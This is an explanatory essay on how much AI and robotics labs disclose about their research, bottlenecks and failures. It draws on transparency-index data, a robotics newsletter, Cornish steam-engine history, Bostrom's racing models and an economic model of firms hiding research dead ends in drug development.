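# Openness about research and failures among competing AI and robotics labs

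## What labs can disclose, and who gains or loses

Companies and research groups that build AI models and robots must decide how much of their work to make public. Some publish papers, code and trained models, while others release a product with a blog post and keep the rest private. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the directors of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) trace modern AI to work that researchers shared freely, such as the back-propagation algorithm for training neural networks and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. They also describe company labs sharing less of their research, including Google DeepMind, which has introduced six-month embargoes on publishing finished papers.

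Much of the debate about openness concerns whether companies should release trained models. But labs also have other information their competitors would like, including which ideas they tried and dropped and how long their money will last.

In a hypothetical case, Lab A and Lab B both want to build a robot hand that folds laundry. Lab A spends a year training one on videos of people folding shirts, and its engineers conclude that video alone will never be enough because it does not record how hard the fingers press. Lab B is three months into the same plan and has budgeted nine more. Lab A could save Lab B most of those nine months with a two-page blog post. But Lab A would earn nothing directly from the post, and while Lab B is busy with the videos, Lab A has one fewer competitor on whatever it tries next. If ten labs are in Lab B's position, investors fund the same failed approach ten more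 times. Outsiders can hardly count how often this happens, since these failures go unpublished.

Lab A has shown at most that video alone is a dead end, meaning a line of research that cannot give the result sought, however well anyone pursues it. Learning from human demonstrations in general is still only a failed attempt, meaning something that did not work as the lab tried it. A team that put pressure-sensing gloves on the people in the videos might well succeed. Labs seldom prove that an approach is a dead end, because an experiment can also fail due to a software bug, too little data or badly chosen settings, and for a long time any of these can look just like a wrong idea.

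### What there is to disclose

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that "open" and "closed" are the wrong categories for AI systems, because a company can open each component of a system to a different degree. These components include computing hardware, data, source code, the trained model, operating records and the people involved. A lab can also disclose different parts of what it knows about its own problems to different degrees, and it is useful to distinguish those parts by what a rival could do with the information and how soon.

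Trained models are the quickest disclosures for a rival to use. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Open weights are those a lab has released for download, with or without the data and code used to produce them. A rival with enough hardware can run such a model on the day it comes out and, if the licence allows, build a product on it, but can't learn from the weights alone how to make the next model.

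A finished method described in a paper takes longer to exploit, because the rival's engineers have to rebuild it and pay for their own training run. That might take weeks for a small improvement and many months for a whole system. Code and data shorten the work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication study in which Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven AI papers that came with both code and data, but only five of fifteen that came with data alone. The samples are tiny, though the difference is in the direction any engineer would expect. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. This hints that secrecy protects a method for months rather than years, but it isn't conclusive, because the labs that caught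 up may have worked out the methods for themselves or had other help.

Some groups go further and practise open development, which means publishing experiments, data, code and mistakes while the work is under way. One example is Marin, a lab that trains language models in public. Rivals can then use a good idea while the group that came up with it is still working on it.

A lab that learns of a rival's failed experiment can cancel or redesign its own immediately, provided it was about to try the same thing. Robotics labs seldom share their failures with one another. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6* compares their demonstration videos to a clip of five good basketball shots that leaves out the preceding hour of misses.

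It is less clear who gains when a lab discloses its current bottlenecks. Most people in robotics already think a shortage of good training data is holding the field back, so a lab reveals almost nothing by admitting to this. It reveals more if it names the task on which its robots stopped improving or the part that keeps breaking. A rival could then solve the problem first, although that may take months or years. A supplier or a university group could also solve it, giving the lab help it did not pay for.

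When a lab discloses a safety incident, such as an accident, misuse by customers or a model's own bad behaviour, a competitor can check its systems for the same weakness within days. This is part of the reason to disclose. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse it has disrupted so that governments, security teams and other AI developers can spot similar threats. However, a competitor's sales staff can also bring up the incident with a customer the next day.

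Business difficulties, such as high costs, an unreliable supplier or a struggling funding round, are probably the most dangerous things to reveal early. They affect a company's runway, the time it can operate before its money runs out. A rival can exploit them without doing any research, by cutting its prices, courting the supplier or offering jobs to nervous staff. Investors and customers also read the news, and if it scares them, the runway gets even shorter.

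Labs can also lose trust by being vague about their suppliers. Genesis AI, a US and French robotics company, released a video of robot hands playing the piano and solving a Rubik's cube. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6*, commenters felt misled because the company had called the device the "Genesis Hand 1.0" although a Chinese manufacturer made the hardware. The newsletter concludes that this didn't invalidate the achievement, and that the company lost trust for no good reason.

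### Copying a success and learning from a failure

A rival that doubts a lab's published method can run it, and if it works, the rival has confirmed the result and can use the method itself. Even if a lab announces a success without the details, competitors learn that the goal is achievable and worth funding.

Claims of failure are harder to verify. Lab B cannot fully check Lab A's conclusion about the videos without spending some of the money that the blog post was supposed to save. Lab B also has reason to doubt the conclusion, because Lab A may have made a mistake and would profit if a competitor dropped a promising idea. Full logs and code reduce this doubt because they let Lab B's engineers look for mistakes themselves.

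Suppose Lab B had $6 million left to spend on the videos, and there is an even chance that the post leads it to stop. If Lab A is right, the post is worth about $3 million to Lab B on average. A company that spends $1 million a month could keep operating for three more months with that money, which could decide whether a small lab survives. But Lab B has gained only money, time and a shorter list of things to try. It still has to find an approach that works, turn it into a product and sell it, whereas a rival that copies a working method has skipped the hardest part of the search.

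The contrast is weaker when the discloser (the lab that makes its own information public) explains why something failed. A lab that tells others "video does not record pressure" has nearly suggested the gloves to them. It may therefore be hard for a lab to warn others off a dead end without also giving them its next idea.

### Three yardsticks

Any disclosure affects the lab that makes it, the lab's rivals, and the field and the public. Judging it fairly means considering each of these effects separately.

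A lab that discloses its research or failures may attract staff, customers and outside help, but it may also lose a lead or invite a lawsuit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they make public, suggests that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data. The index also finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest. It suggests that this is because business customers take on a model's risks when they build on it, and so want to know what is in it.

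When a lab discloses its research, rivals save time and money and can copy some of the work. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Disclosure can also harm a rival. A company that charges for its model may lose customers if another lab releases one that is nearly as good for free.

The field gains when labs stop repeating one another's work and outsiders can check their results. The public gets better products sooner, but sometimes also new dangers. Nobel and colleagues give examples of both from open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 diagnosed difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital about as well as leading proprietary AI. They also describe how criminals used the open model GPT-J to build WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails.

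These effects can easily conflict. If Lab A publishes and Lab B uses the saved months to reach the market first, the public gets its laundry robot sooner, Lab B prospers and Lab A may close. Other labs will notice what happened to Lab A, so a disclosure that helps everyone else this year can lead to less disclosure later, a harm nobody sees at the time. Secrecy can instead help one lab while its competitors spend their investors' money on things that lab already knows do not work.

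A lab's commercial success is weak evidence about whether openness helps it. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world in 2025, and it scored 35 out of 100 on their transparency index, while IBM scored 95. But OpenAI also had talent, money and an early lead in consumer chatbots, and IBM sells to corporate buyers who want documentation. Success may also lead to secrecy, because a lab with a valuable product has more to hide, and a struggling lab may open up because it has little left to protect. Better evidence would come from comparing one lab before and after a change of policy, or from signs that the disclosure itself had an effect, such as a recruit who came because of a paper or a rival that demonstrably reused the code.

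### How open the leading developers are

The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. The average score was 40.69.

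That compares with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team rewrote the test after the 2024 edition. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged ones, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher.

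Still, some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train its model) in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked third overall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* highlights the drops in score for Meta, from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral, from 55 to 18.

Companies are most guarded about what rivals would most like to know. They averaged 9.2 on the 34 indicators for what goes into a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored three or fewer, and Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney scored zero. A year later, the leading companies still do not publish the training compute of their latest models, as Bachler (2026) complains in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Without published figures,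 neither governments nor competitors can tell how much of a new model's improvement came from more hardware and how much from better ideas.

Companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much else. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies whose models anyone can download, scored 32 and 26. Of the thirteen companies, only IBM released the code that would let others train its model.

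Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on what each company chooses, since on the same topics some disclose nearly everything and others nothing. That seems right but incomplete, because in their own comparison of business models, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. If corporate customers are the reason, incentives also affect openness, and most of the largest developers have weaker incentives to disclose.

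Research conferences seem to show the opposite trend. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to review 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The standard for openness was lenient. A paper counted as having open data if it used a well-known public dataset, which a company can do without releasing any data of its own. For code, the model checked for a statement or link offering it, but not whether the link worked or the code was complete.

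The rise is also compatible with companies becoming more secretive. The share of papers with at least one industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the work companies still present at conferences may no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, the average published paper becomes more open as companies withhold their more valuable work.

Neither measure captures how often labs report failures. The index has indicators for disclosing security incidents and misuse, but none for research that did not work. The closest indicators credit companies for revealing the total cost of building a model or how much computing power they used, including for experiments. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed either. IBM said one small model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trial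 runs to find good training settings) and another $2 million for the final pre-training run. These figures don't show what IBM learned from the trial runs.

The conference study came closer. Coakley and colleagues started from 400 older papers that one of them, Odd Erik Gundersen, and a colleague had labelled by hand for an earlier study. One of the labels recorded whether the main result was positive or negative, and only 23 papers were negative. That was too few to test whether the language model recognised such papers reliably, so they left the question out of the large survey.

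## The argument for sharing failures before there is a market

In May 2026 a robotics newsletter argued that labs should publish their failures for their own good. The main essay in *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6*, "There are no robotics companies", answers a post by York Yang, a co-founder of the robotics start-up DYNA. Yang had written that investors expect useful robots much sooner than most companies can deliver them. The essay agrees, and advises labs that are short of time to tell one another what they are doing. It makes three claims:

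1. Firms such as Physical Intelligence, Figure, Skild and DYNA are really research labs, because they do not yet sell anything at a profit. They therefore have a limited runway.
2. This far from a useful product, today's leader probably does not predict tomorrow's winner.
3. It is therefore rational for these labs to be open about their research, their bottlenecks, what isn't working and their business problems.

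The argument is that keeping a secret helps a lab only if the lab survives long enough to sell something. NVIDIA, Google and Tesla can fund robotics out of their research budgets for years, but the independent labs have little besides their investors' money. Even fifth place in a multi-trillion-dollar industry would be a good result, so on this view the labs should worry less about one another and more about the chance that general-purpose robots arrive too late for all of them.

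### Labs without customers

The claim that these firms are research labs is fairly well supported. Robohorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026), a summary of Yang's post, repeats Elon Musk's admission in January 2026 that effectively none of Tesla's Optimus robots were doing useful work in its factories. It also cites figures from the share prospectus of Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. Research and education customers brought in 73.6% of Unitree's revenue. Industrial customers brought in 9%, mostly for robots that greet visitors or guide tours, and real manufacturing work earned the company about $2 million.

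There are exceptions. Unitree has a real business, though it mostly sells robots to other labs. In January 2026, Dyna Robotics announced that its robots had folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at a laundry in Sacramento, or over 2,000 a day. The work is useful, but the company did not say whether it was profitable.

Labs rarely publish their monthly spending, so outsiders can't tell which of them are close to running out of money. DYNA raised $120 million in 2025 at a valuation of more than $600 million, according to OODA Loop's *Dyna Robotics Raises $120 Million in Funding From Nvidia, Amazon*. That money would last two years if the company spent $5 million a month, and one year if it spent $10 million.

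### Would a faster field keep a lab alive?

Suppose ten labs each have enough money for 30 months but need 36 months to build a robot that sells. Each lab knows of a different failed approach, and learning of it would save every other lab a month. If they all keep quiet, all ten close. If they all publish, each saves nine months, needs only 27, and survives.

If only one lab publishes, the other nine need 35 months and it still needs 36, so all ten still close. If nine publish and one doesn't, that one needs 27 months and the others need 28. Publishing does not by itself keep a lab open longer. The lab benefits only if its example persuades others to publish, or if someone builds on its work and shares the result.

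The essay moves from what would be good for the labs together to what is rational for each of them without justifying the step. The gap narrows if a lab's rank doesn't matter at this stage, because publishing then takes only the time needed to write the post, and even a small chance that others will follow makes that worthwhile. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that leading now doesn't make a lab more likely to win later.

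There is some evidence that robotics labs can save one another time. In the newsletter's next issue, Robotic Learning describes Open X-Embodiment, for which Google DeepMind organised many labs to pool their robot data. Models trained on the pool improved immediately, and data from one kind of robot helped quite different robots. According to the issue, all robotics companies would benefit from larger shared datasets. The project suggests that one lab's experience can be useful to another with different hardware. But the pooled data were mostly recordings of robots doing tasks, so the project doesn't show how much a written account of a failed approach would help.

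### What investors pay for

The essay supports its claim about leaders by listing what nobody knows yet, such as the best shape for a robot, how to collect enough good data and whether one firm should develop both hardware and software. If these questions are open, a lab that leads in one approach may have chosen the wrong one. This reasoning is sensible, but the essay does not examine how often early leaders won in comparable industries.

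It also compares a lab to someone interviewing to be a hedge fund analyst. The applicant has to name some promising stocks, and the interviewer could steal the ideas without hiring anyone. But an analyst needs more than one good idea, so an applicant who depends on a single idea would probably do badly in the job. The comparison fits a lab that keeps producing ideas better than one that has spent most of its money on a single finding. Also, unlike the applicant, a lab that publishes isn't being considered for anything in particular.

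Investors seem, to some extent, to fund the field as a whole. If they gave most of their money to whichever lab seemed to be ahead, a lab's current rank would matter even in an unpredictable field. Yang's post reports 235 deals worth over $18 billion between 2022 and 2025, with the annual total rising from $2.86 billion to $8.76 billion. Other counts are much higher. Bram Vanderborght, a Belgian roboticist, puts 2025 alone at $40.7 billion, presumably because he counts more kinds of company. By either count, investors put in a lot of money while the new robots were doing hardly any paid work.

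But they didn't spread it evenly. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) notes that Figure raised $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion at the time and had installed more than a million. Figure's round alone was more than a tenth of Yang's total for 2025. A lab with that much money can hire more researchers and buy more data than its rivals, so even an undeserved lead may become real. One company's valuation isn't conclusive, but it gives labs a reason to care about looking like the leader.

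This makes it awkward to publish failures. There is no accepted test of how good a general-purpose robot is, and Robotic Learning says it is hard to tell a breakthrough from a good video. If two labs have equally unreliable robots and only one says so, investors may well prefer the other. They might instead take an honest report as a sign of competence, and an investor who knows the field probably would. There is little evidence either way, but openness doesn't guarantee funding. The open-source robot maker K-Scale Labs never closed its Series A funding round, according to Rui Xu, its former chief operating officer.

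### Losing to a bigger rival

According to the essay, a lab that shares what it knows can still lose to a company with more factories or money. The essay predicts that future research, the choice of market, manufacturing capacity and hardware integration will decide the winners. It describes secrecy as reasonable for a company betting on manufacturing, such as Tesla, which shares nothing, and concedes that Unitree might end up with all the profits.

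Foley's *From Punchline to Platform* puts Unitree's 2025 shipments at about 5,500 robots, over 35 times as many as Figure had shipped in total when it raised its $1 billion. A small lab's only advantage may be better software. If it publishes a better way to control a robot's hands, Unitree could put that method into thousands of machines while the lab is still looking for a factory.

Publishing a failure is less risky for a small lab than publishing a method. In the laundry example, a warning about a failed approach was worth $3 million on average to Lab B, or three months of runway. Tesla would save money too, but it could stay in business without the $3 million. If small labs warn one another about failures, they gain time to stay open that their larger rivals don't need. But the larger rivals also get the warnings for free, and they can afford to try more of the alternatives.

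The essay's advice to disclose business problems is much harder to justify. Its argument is that shared knowledge speeds up research, but a rival's engineers learn almost nothing from hearing that a lab's next funding round is going badly. A warning about an unreliable supplier could be worth sharing. But news of most other business troubles can shorten a lab's runway further, so the essay's first premise seems to be a reason to keep quiet about them.

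The essay also predicts that openness will be temporary. It argues that Physical Intelligence, which publishes much of its research, gains more than it loses by doing so, but that this will reverse as the company approaches a product or a major breakthrough. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for sharing now, because a lab that expects its rivals to stop publishing next year has less reason to help them this year in the hope of getting something back. Labs could partly solve this by exchanging findings at the same time, so that none has to wait for the others to reciprocate.

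According to the essay, though, some labs are probably silent because they have no time to write up their work, rather than for strategic reasons, and many of the smaller labs will not survive whatever they do.

### Learning by putting robots to work

Yang's own solution is to deploy robots early. Robots in real workplaces fail in ways that lab tests miss, the lab uses those failures to improve its model, and the improved robots can do more paid work. In Robohorizon's account of the argument, most robotics labs have barely started on this and are feeding their models ever more data in the hope that ability will emerge. Shipping a robot that then goes unused is not enough. Yang judges progress by whether each deployment goes faster than the previous one, which depends on unglamorous tools for repairing robots remotely, collecting data and updating software.

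The newsletter calls this a viable approach and possibly the only one that will work, because a robot that earns money also makes the lab's funding last longer. Yang has an interest in the advice, since DYNA sells robots that it deploys this way. But Yang's post also reports on the company's ten months of running robots in production.

Deployment can be a slow way to learn. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* gives the example of a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. The robot took about four months to improve from a 90.2% success rate to 98%. As a robot improves, it produces fewer of the failures its engineers need to study. Collecting 100 failures would take about 1,000 attempts at a 90.2% success rate and 5,000 at 98%.

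Five labs with similar robots could collect those 100 failures in 1,000 attempts each if they pooled their records. A lab could therefore follow both Yang's advice and the newsletter's. However, the records would have taken each lab months of work in a customer's laundry or factory, and a rival without customers could get them only if the lab shared them. Following Yang's advice will probably give a lab more failures worth sharing, but also more reason to keep them private.

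Yang's post is a small act of openness because it tells competitors what DYNA found difficult. It may also help the company hire. Two days earlier, Yang posted a similar warning that deployment is difficult, with a link to a DYNA job advertisement.

### Cornwall's steam engines

Competing businesses have shared their results for decades at a time. In the early nineteenth century, the copper and tin mines of Cornwall used steam engines to pump out water and had to bring in their coal by sea. According to P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*, James Watt's patent on an efficient engine lasted until 1800, and mine owners resented his refusal to license it cheaply. In 1811 a mine manager named Joel Lean began a monthly publication, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the performance of individual engines at many of the mines. The main measure was "duty", the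 weight of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. Engineers could see from the tables which engines did well and which did badly.

Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, presents the Cornish mines as an example of "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for competing firms sharing technical knowledge. Nuvolari argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation, and that historians had paid too much attention to patents.

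P2P Foundation's *Open Innovation in the 18th Century Cornish Tin Mines* reports that by 1845 the engines were more than three times as efficient as the engine that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton were selling in 1800. That is an average improvement of about 2.5% a year. The same account also reports that progress had stalled while Boulton and Watt were dominant, and that engineers patented none of the improvements they made during the open period.

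It isn't clear how much of this was due to the reports. The end of Watt's patent also freed engineers to alter the design, and Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf introduced engines that used higher-pressure steam. Progress might have been quick without any publication, though engineers would have found it harder to tell which changes worked.

The mines also had unusually little to lose by publishing. Ore prices depended on a much larger market for metals, so a mine that pumped more cheaply did not take customers from the mine next door. Each mine also owned its ore, which readers of the *Reporter* could not copy. The engineers made their living by installing and improving engines, so good published results advertised their work.

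If two companies sell laundry robots to the same hotels, a cheaper robot from one takes sales from the other. Robotics labs without products are closer to the Cornish mines because they have few customers, but they still compete for investors and researchers. They also have no equivalent of duty, the single, independently compiled number that Cornish engineers used to compare very different engines. A mine that reported its figures could see its neighbours' figures in the same publication, so it got something in return for taking part, and boasting became harder. Robotics labs would need to agree on a common test before they could copy this arrangement.

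### Why a selfish lab might publish

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses mining as one of its examples. A mining company that invents a way to reach deeper ore profits from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique. Economists call the ore a complementary asset, something whose value rises because of the invention. A software company can likewise give its program away and charge for technical support. For a robotics lab, the asset might be a factory or a contract with a hotel chain, but most of the young labs have neither.

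Bostrom gives other selfish reasons to publish, and these fit the young labs better. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that allows it can hire better people. This probably matters most for talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. The originator of an idea also gets a head start, even without a patent, because rivals need time to rebuild it. A lab that does original research also develops the skill to understand and use other people's, so the research can be worth doing even if everyone can read the results.

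These reasons apply mostly to successes. A researcher can build a reputation on a careful study of why something failed, but a new ability is surely easier to show off. A head start on an approach that doesn't work is useless. The best selfish reason to publish a failure may be that someone outside the lab might spot the mistake and correct it for free.

Bostrom also distinguishes one lab's decision to be more open from a law or custom that makes every lab do so. Such a rule would reduce duplicated work, but it could also make research less profitable and lead firms to do less of it. Bostrom finds the overall effect on progress ambiguous. When a single lab opens up voluntarily, the other labs keep most of their incentives, so the case that openness speeds up progress is stronger. But he cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist who gives inventions away sometimes slows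 growth by driving out too much commercial research.

### The racing objection

Bostrom's main worry about openness concerns the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. With a two-year lead, it has time to do this. If several rivals are only weeks behind, it has to either skip the work or let a less careful developer overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

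A larger group at the front is more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom also sees an advantage in a close race, because one small group is then less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He thinks openness probably does more good than harm in the short and medium term, but he doesn't reach a conclusion about the long term.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models part of this worry mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

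A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

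If the teams know all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses *s* equal to the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more caution the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. In the case between these, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

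| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but real labs know a good deal about their own systems, so the more useful comparison is between private and full information, shown in the last two columns. For two bitter rivals, learning about each other raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With five teams, it makes almost no difference, and the number of teams matters far more. When enmity is lower and skill counts for less, as in the bottom row, full information is safer than private information.

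The model covers only what labs know about one another's progress, but labs disclose more than that when they publish. It also treats capabilities as fixed, so no team can learn from another's mistakes. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8, the risk of disaster is 20%. If the runner-up could use the leader's published failures to cut the gap to 0.5, the risk would rise to 50%. This example puts numbers on Bostrom's objection, although nobody knows how to measure a real lab's lead on this scale.

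Secrecy about progress could make it harder for AI labs to keep an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have made such an agreement, and assumes that each can see the other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and varied the maximum risk they faced. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader takes more risks when its rival is close. If trailing labs are the more dangerous ones, helping them catch up might make them more careful. But a game among volunteers is weak evidence about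 companies. A lab that reads about a rival's progress may also learn that it is behind, which could make it less careful.

The racing objection is much weaker for a lab building laundry-folding robots, since a bad one can do only limited damage. It is stronger for developers of the most capable AI systems, but it depends on what they publish. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good even in the long term, and that source code, scientific findings and possibly information about capabilities are riskier to share. A report that a safety method failed would be among the safer things to publish, unless it also explained how to build a stronger system.

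## Drug development: why firms hide dead ends, and what rivals learn from them

Drug companies face the same choice as Lab A, with far more money at stake. Several often try to treat a disease in the same way, and each discovers separately that its compounds are toxic or do not work. Economists know more about these failures than about those of AI and robotics labs, because clinical trials leave good public records.

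*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why a firm that finds a dead end keeps quiet about it, and what is lost as a result. The paper introduces the problem with two stories from mathematics. In one, the Polymath Project, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. Twenty-seven people posted more than 800 comments, including many wrong turns that the others could then avoid, and in 37 days they solved a more general version of the problem.

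Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. He published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release it, in case someone else repaired it and took the prize. Wiles and Gowers's volunteers worked on problems too different for a useful comparison of speed, but only Wiles risked losing a prize by showing his mistakes.

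### A race with a second prize

In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms compete to develop drugs. Both start on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end. They can also switch to a safe line, a less valuable drug that is certain to work. The first firm to finish either drug gets that drug's whole value. A firm can work on only one line at a time and can't return to a line it has left.

Each firm reaches an answer at an unpredictable moment, and its discovery rate, λ, is roughly its chance of doing so in any given month. If a firm gets a good answer on the risky line, it patents the drug and its rival finds out, but a bad answer is known only to the firm that found it. Neither firm can see which line the other is working on.

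Akcigit and Liu choose their numbers to resemble the drug industry around 2000. The risky drug is worth $1.4 billion but has only a one-in-six chance of working, so finding out whether it works is worth $233 million on average. The safe drug is worth $87 million. Reaching an answer on either drug costs an average of $63 million, leaving $24 million net for the safe one. The stronger firm's discovery rate is 6.5% a month, and the weaker firm's is 2.6%.

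If the weaker firm discovers that the risky line is a dead end, it will move to the safe line whether or not it tells anyone. If it announces the result, the stronger firm will move too and probably finish first. By the model's formulas, the weaker firm's prospects are then worth $6.6 million. If it says nothing, it has the safe line to itself until the stronger firm reaches the same dead end, and its prospects are worth $11.1 million. Staying silent is therefore worth $4.5 million to the weaker firm. The stronger firm gains nearly as much from silence when it is the first to find out.

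The rival loses much more than this. The stronger firm, which spends about $4.1 million a month on research, continues for an average of 11.4 months with a line of research that the weaker firm knows to be a dead end. It spends about $47 million in that time that it could have put into the safe drug. In the same position, the weaker firm wastes 9.6 months and about $16 million.

Akcigit and Liu call this loss the dead-end inefficiency. Secrecy also causes what they call the early-switching inefficiency, in which a firm abandons a risky line of research that might have worked. The firm has found nothing wrong with the line, but after hearing nothing from its rival for a long time, it begins to suspect that the line is a dead end.

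### What a firm learns from silence

In the model, successes are public, so a firm can learn about the risky line from its rival's silence. Let µ0 be the initial chance that the line is good, t the number of months since the start, and λ the rival's discovery rate. If the line is good, the firm hears nothing only when the rival has not yet reached an answer, which has probability e^(−λt).

If the line is a dead end, there is another way for the firm to hear nothing. The rival may have reached the dead end and moved to the safe drug without finishing it yet, which has a probability of λt × e^(−λt). Silence is therefore 1 + λt times as likely if the line is a dead end. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the firm's belief that the line is good:

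µ(t) = µ0 / (1 + (1 − µ0)λt)

For the weaker firm, µ0 is 1/6 and its rival's λ is 0.065. After 36 months, λt is 2.34 and (1 − µ0)λt is 1.95, so the firm's belief is 0.167 divided by 2.95, or about 5.6%, down from 16.7% at the start and 10.1% after a year. The firm's own lack of results doesn't affect its belief, because good and bad answers take equally long to arrive in the model.

A 5.6% chance of a $1.4 billion drug is worth $79 million. A firm that finishes the risky line can also compete for the safe drug afterwards, which adds about $8 million. The total, $87 million, equals the value of the safe drug, so the weaker firm switches at 36 months. In Akcigit and Liu's simulations, this happens in almost 12% of races.

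The stronger firm learns less from a slower rival's silence. After 36 months, it still sees a 9.4% chance that the risky line is good, which is high enough for it to stay on that line until it gets an answer. But if the line is good, only one firm is now looking for the drug instead of two.

A firm can also reveal a dead end by patenting a different drug. If the weaker firm patents the safe drug in month 35, the stronger firm can conclude that the risky line is a dead end, because its rival would not otherwise have abandoned it so soon. If the patent comes in month 37, the stronger firm learns nothing about the risky line, since its rival may have just lost patience.

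### The cost of secrecy

Akcigit and Liu compare this race with one in which the firms share everything they find and work for their joint benefit:

| | Dead ends kept secret | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per risky drug | 14.9 firm-years | 11 firm-years |
| Research cost per risky drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Weaker firm's average time on a risky line | 16.1 months | 10.9 months |
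| Stronger firm's average time on a risky line | 13.8 months | 10.9 months |

Only one risky line in six is good, so producing a risky drug takes six attempts on average. If two firms share their results, both stop work on a line as soon as either has an answer, and six attempts take about 11 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm working for one year). If they keep their results secret, six attempts take 14.9 firm-years. Sharing would save 26% of the time and 23% of the money.

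Secrecy does this much harm even when the safe drug is worth almost nothing. When Akcigit and Liu reduce the drug's net value to $1, secrecy still costs the two firms $19.3 million, or 12% of what they would be worth together if they shared everything. The firm that finds the dead end prefers to have the $1 prize to itself, so it hides the result, and its rival keeps spending millions of dollars a month on the risky line. If the safe drug is worth nothing, the firm gains nothing by hiding the dead end.

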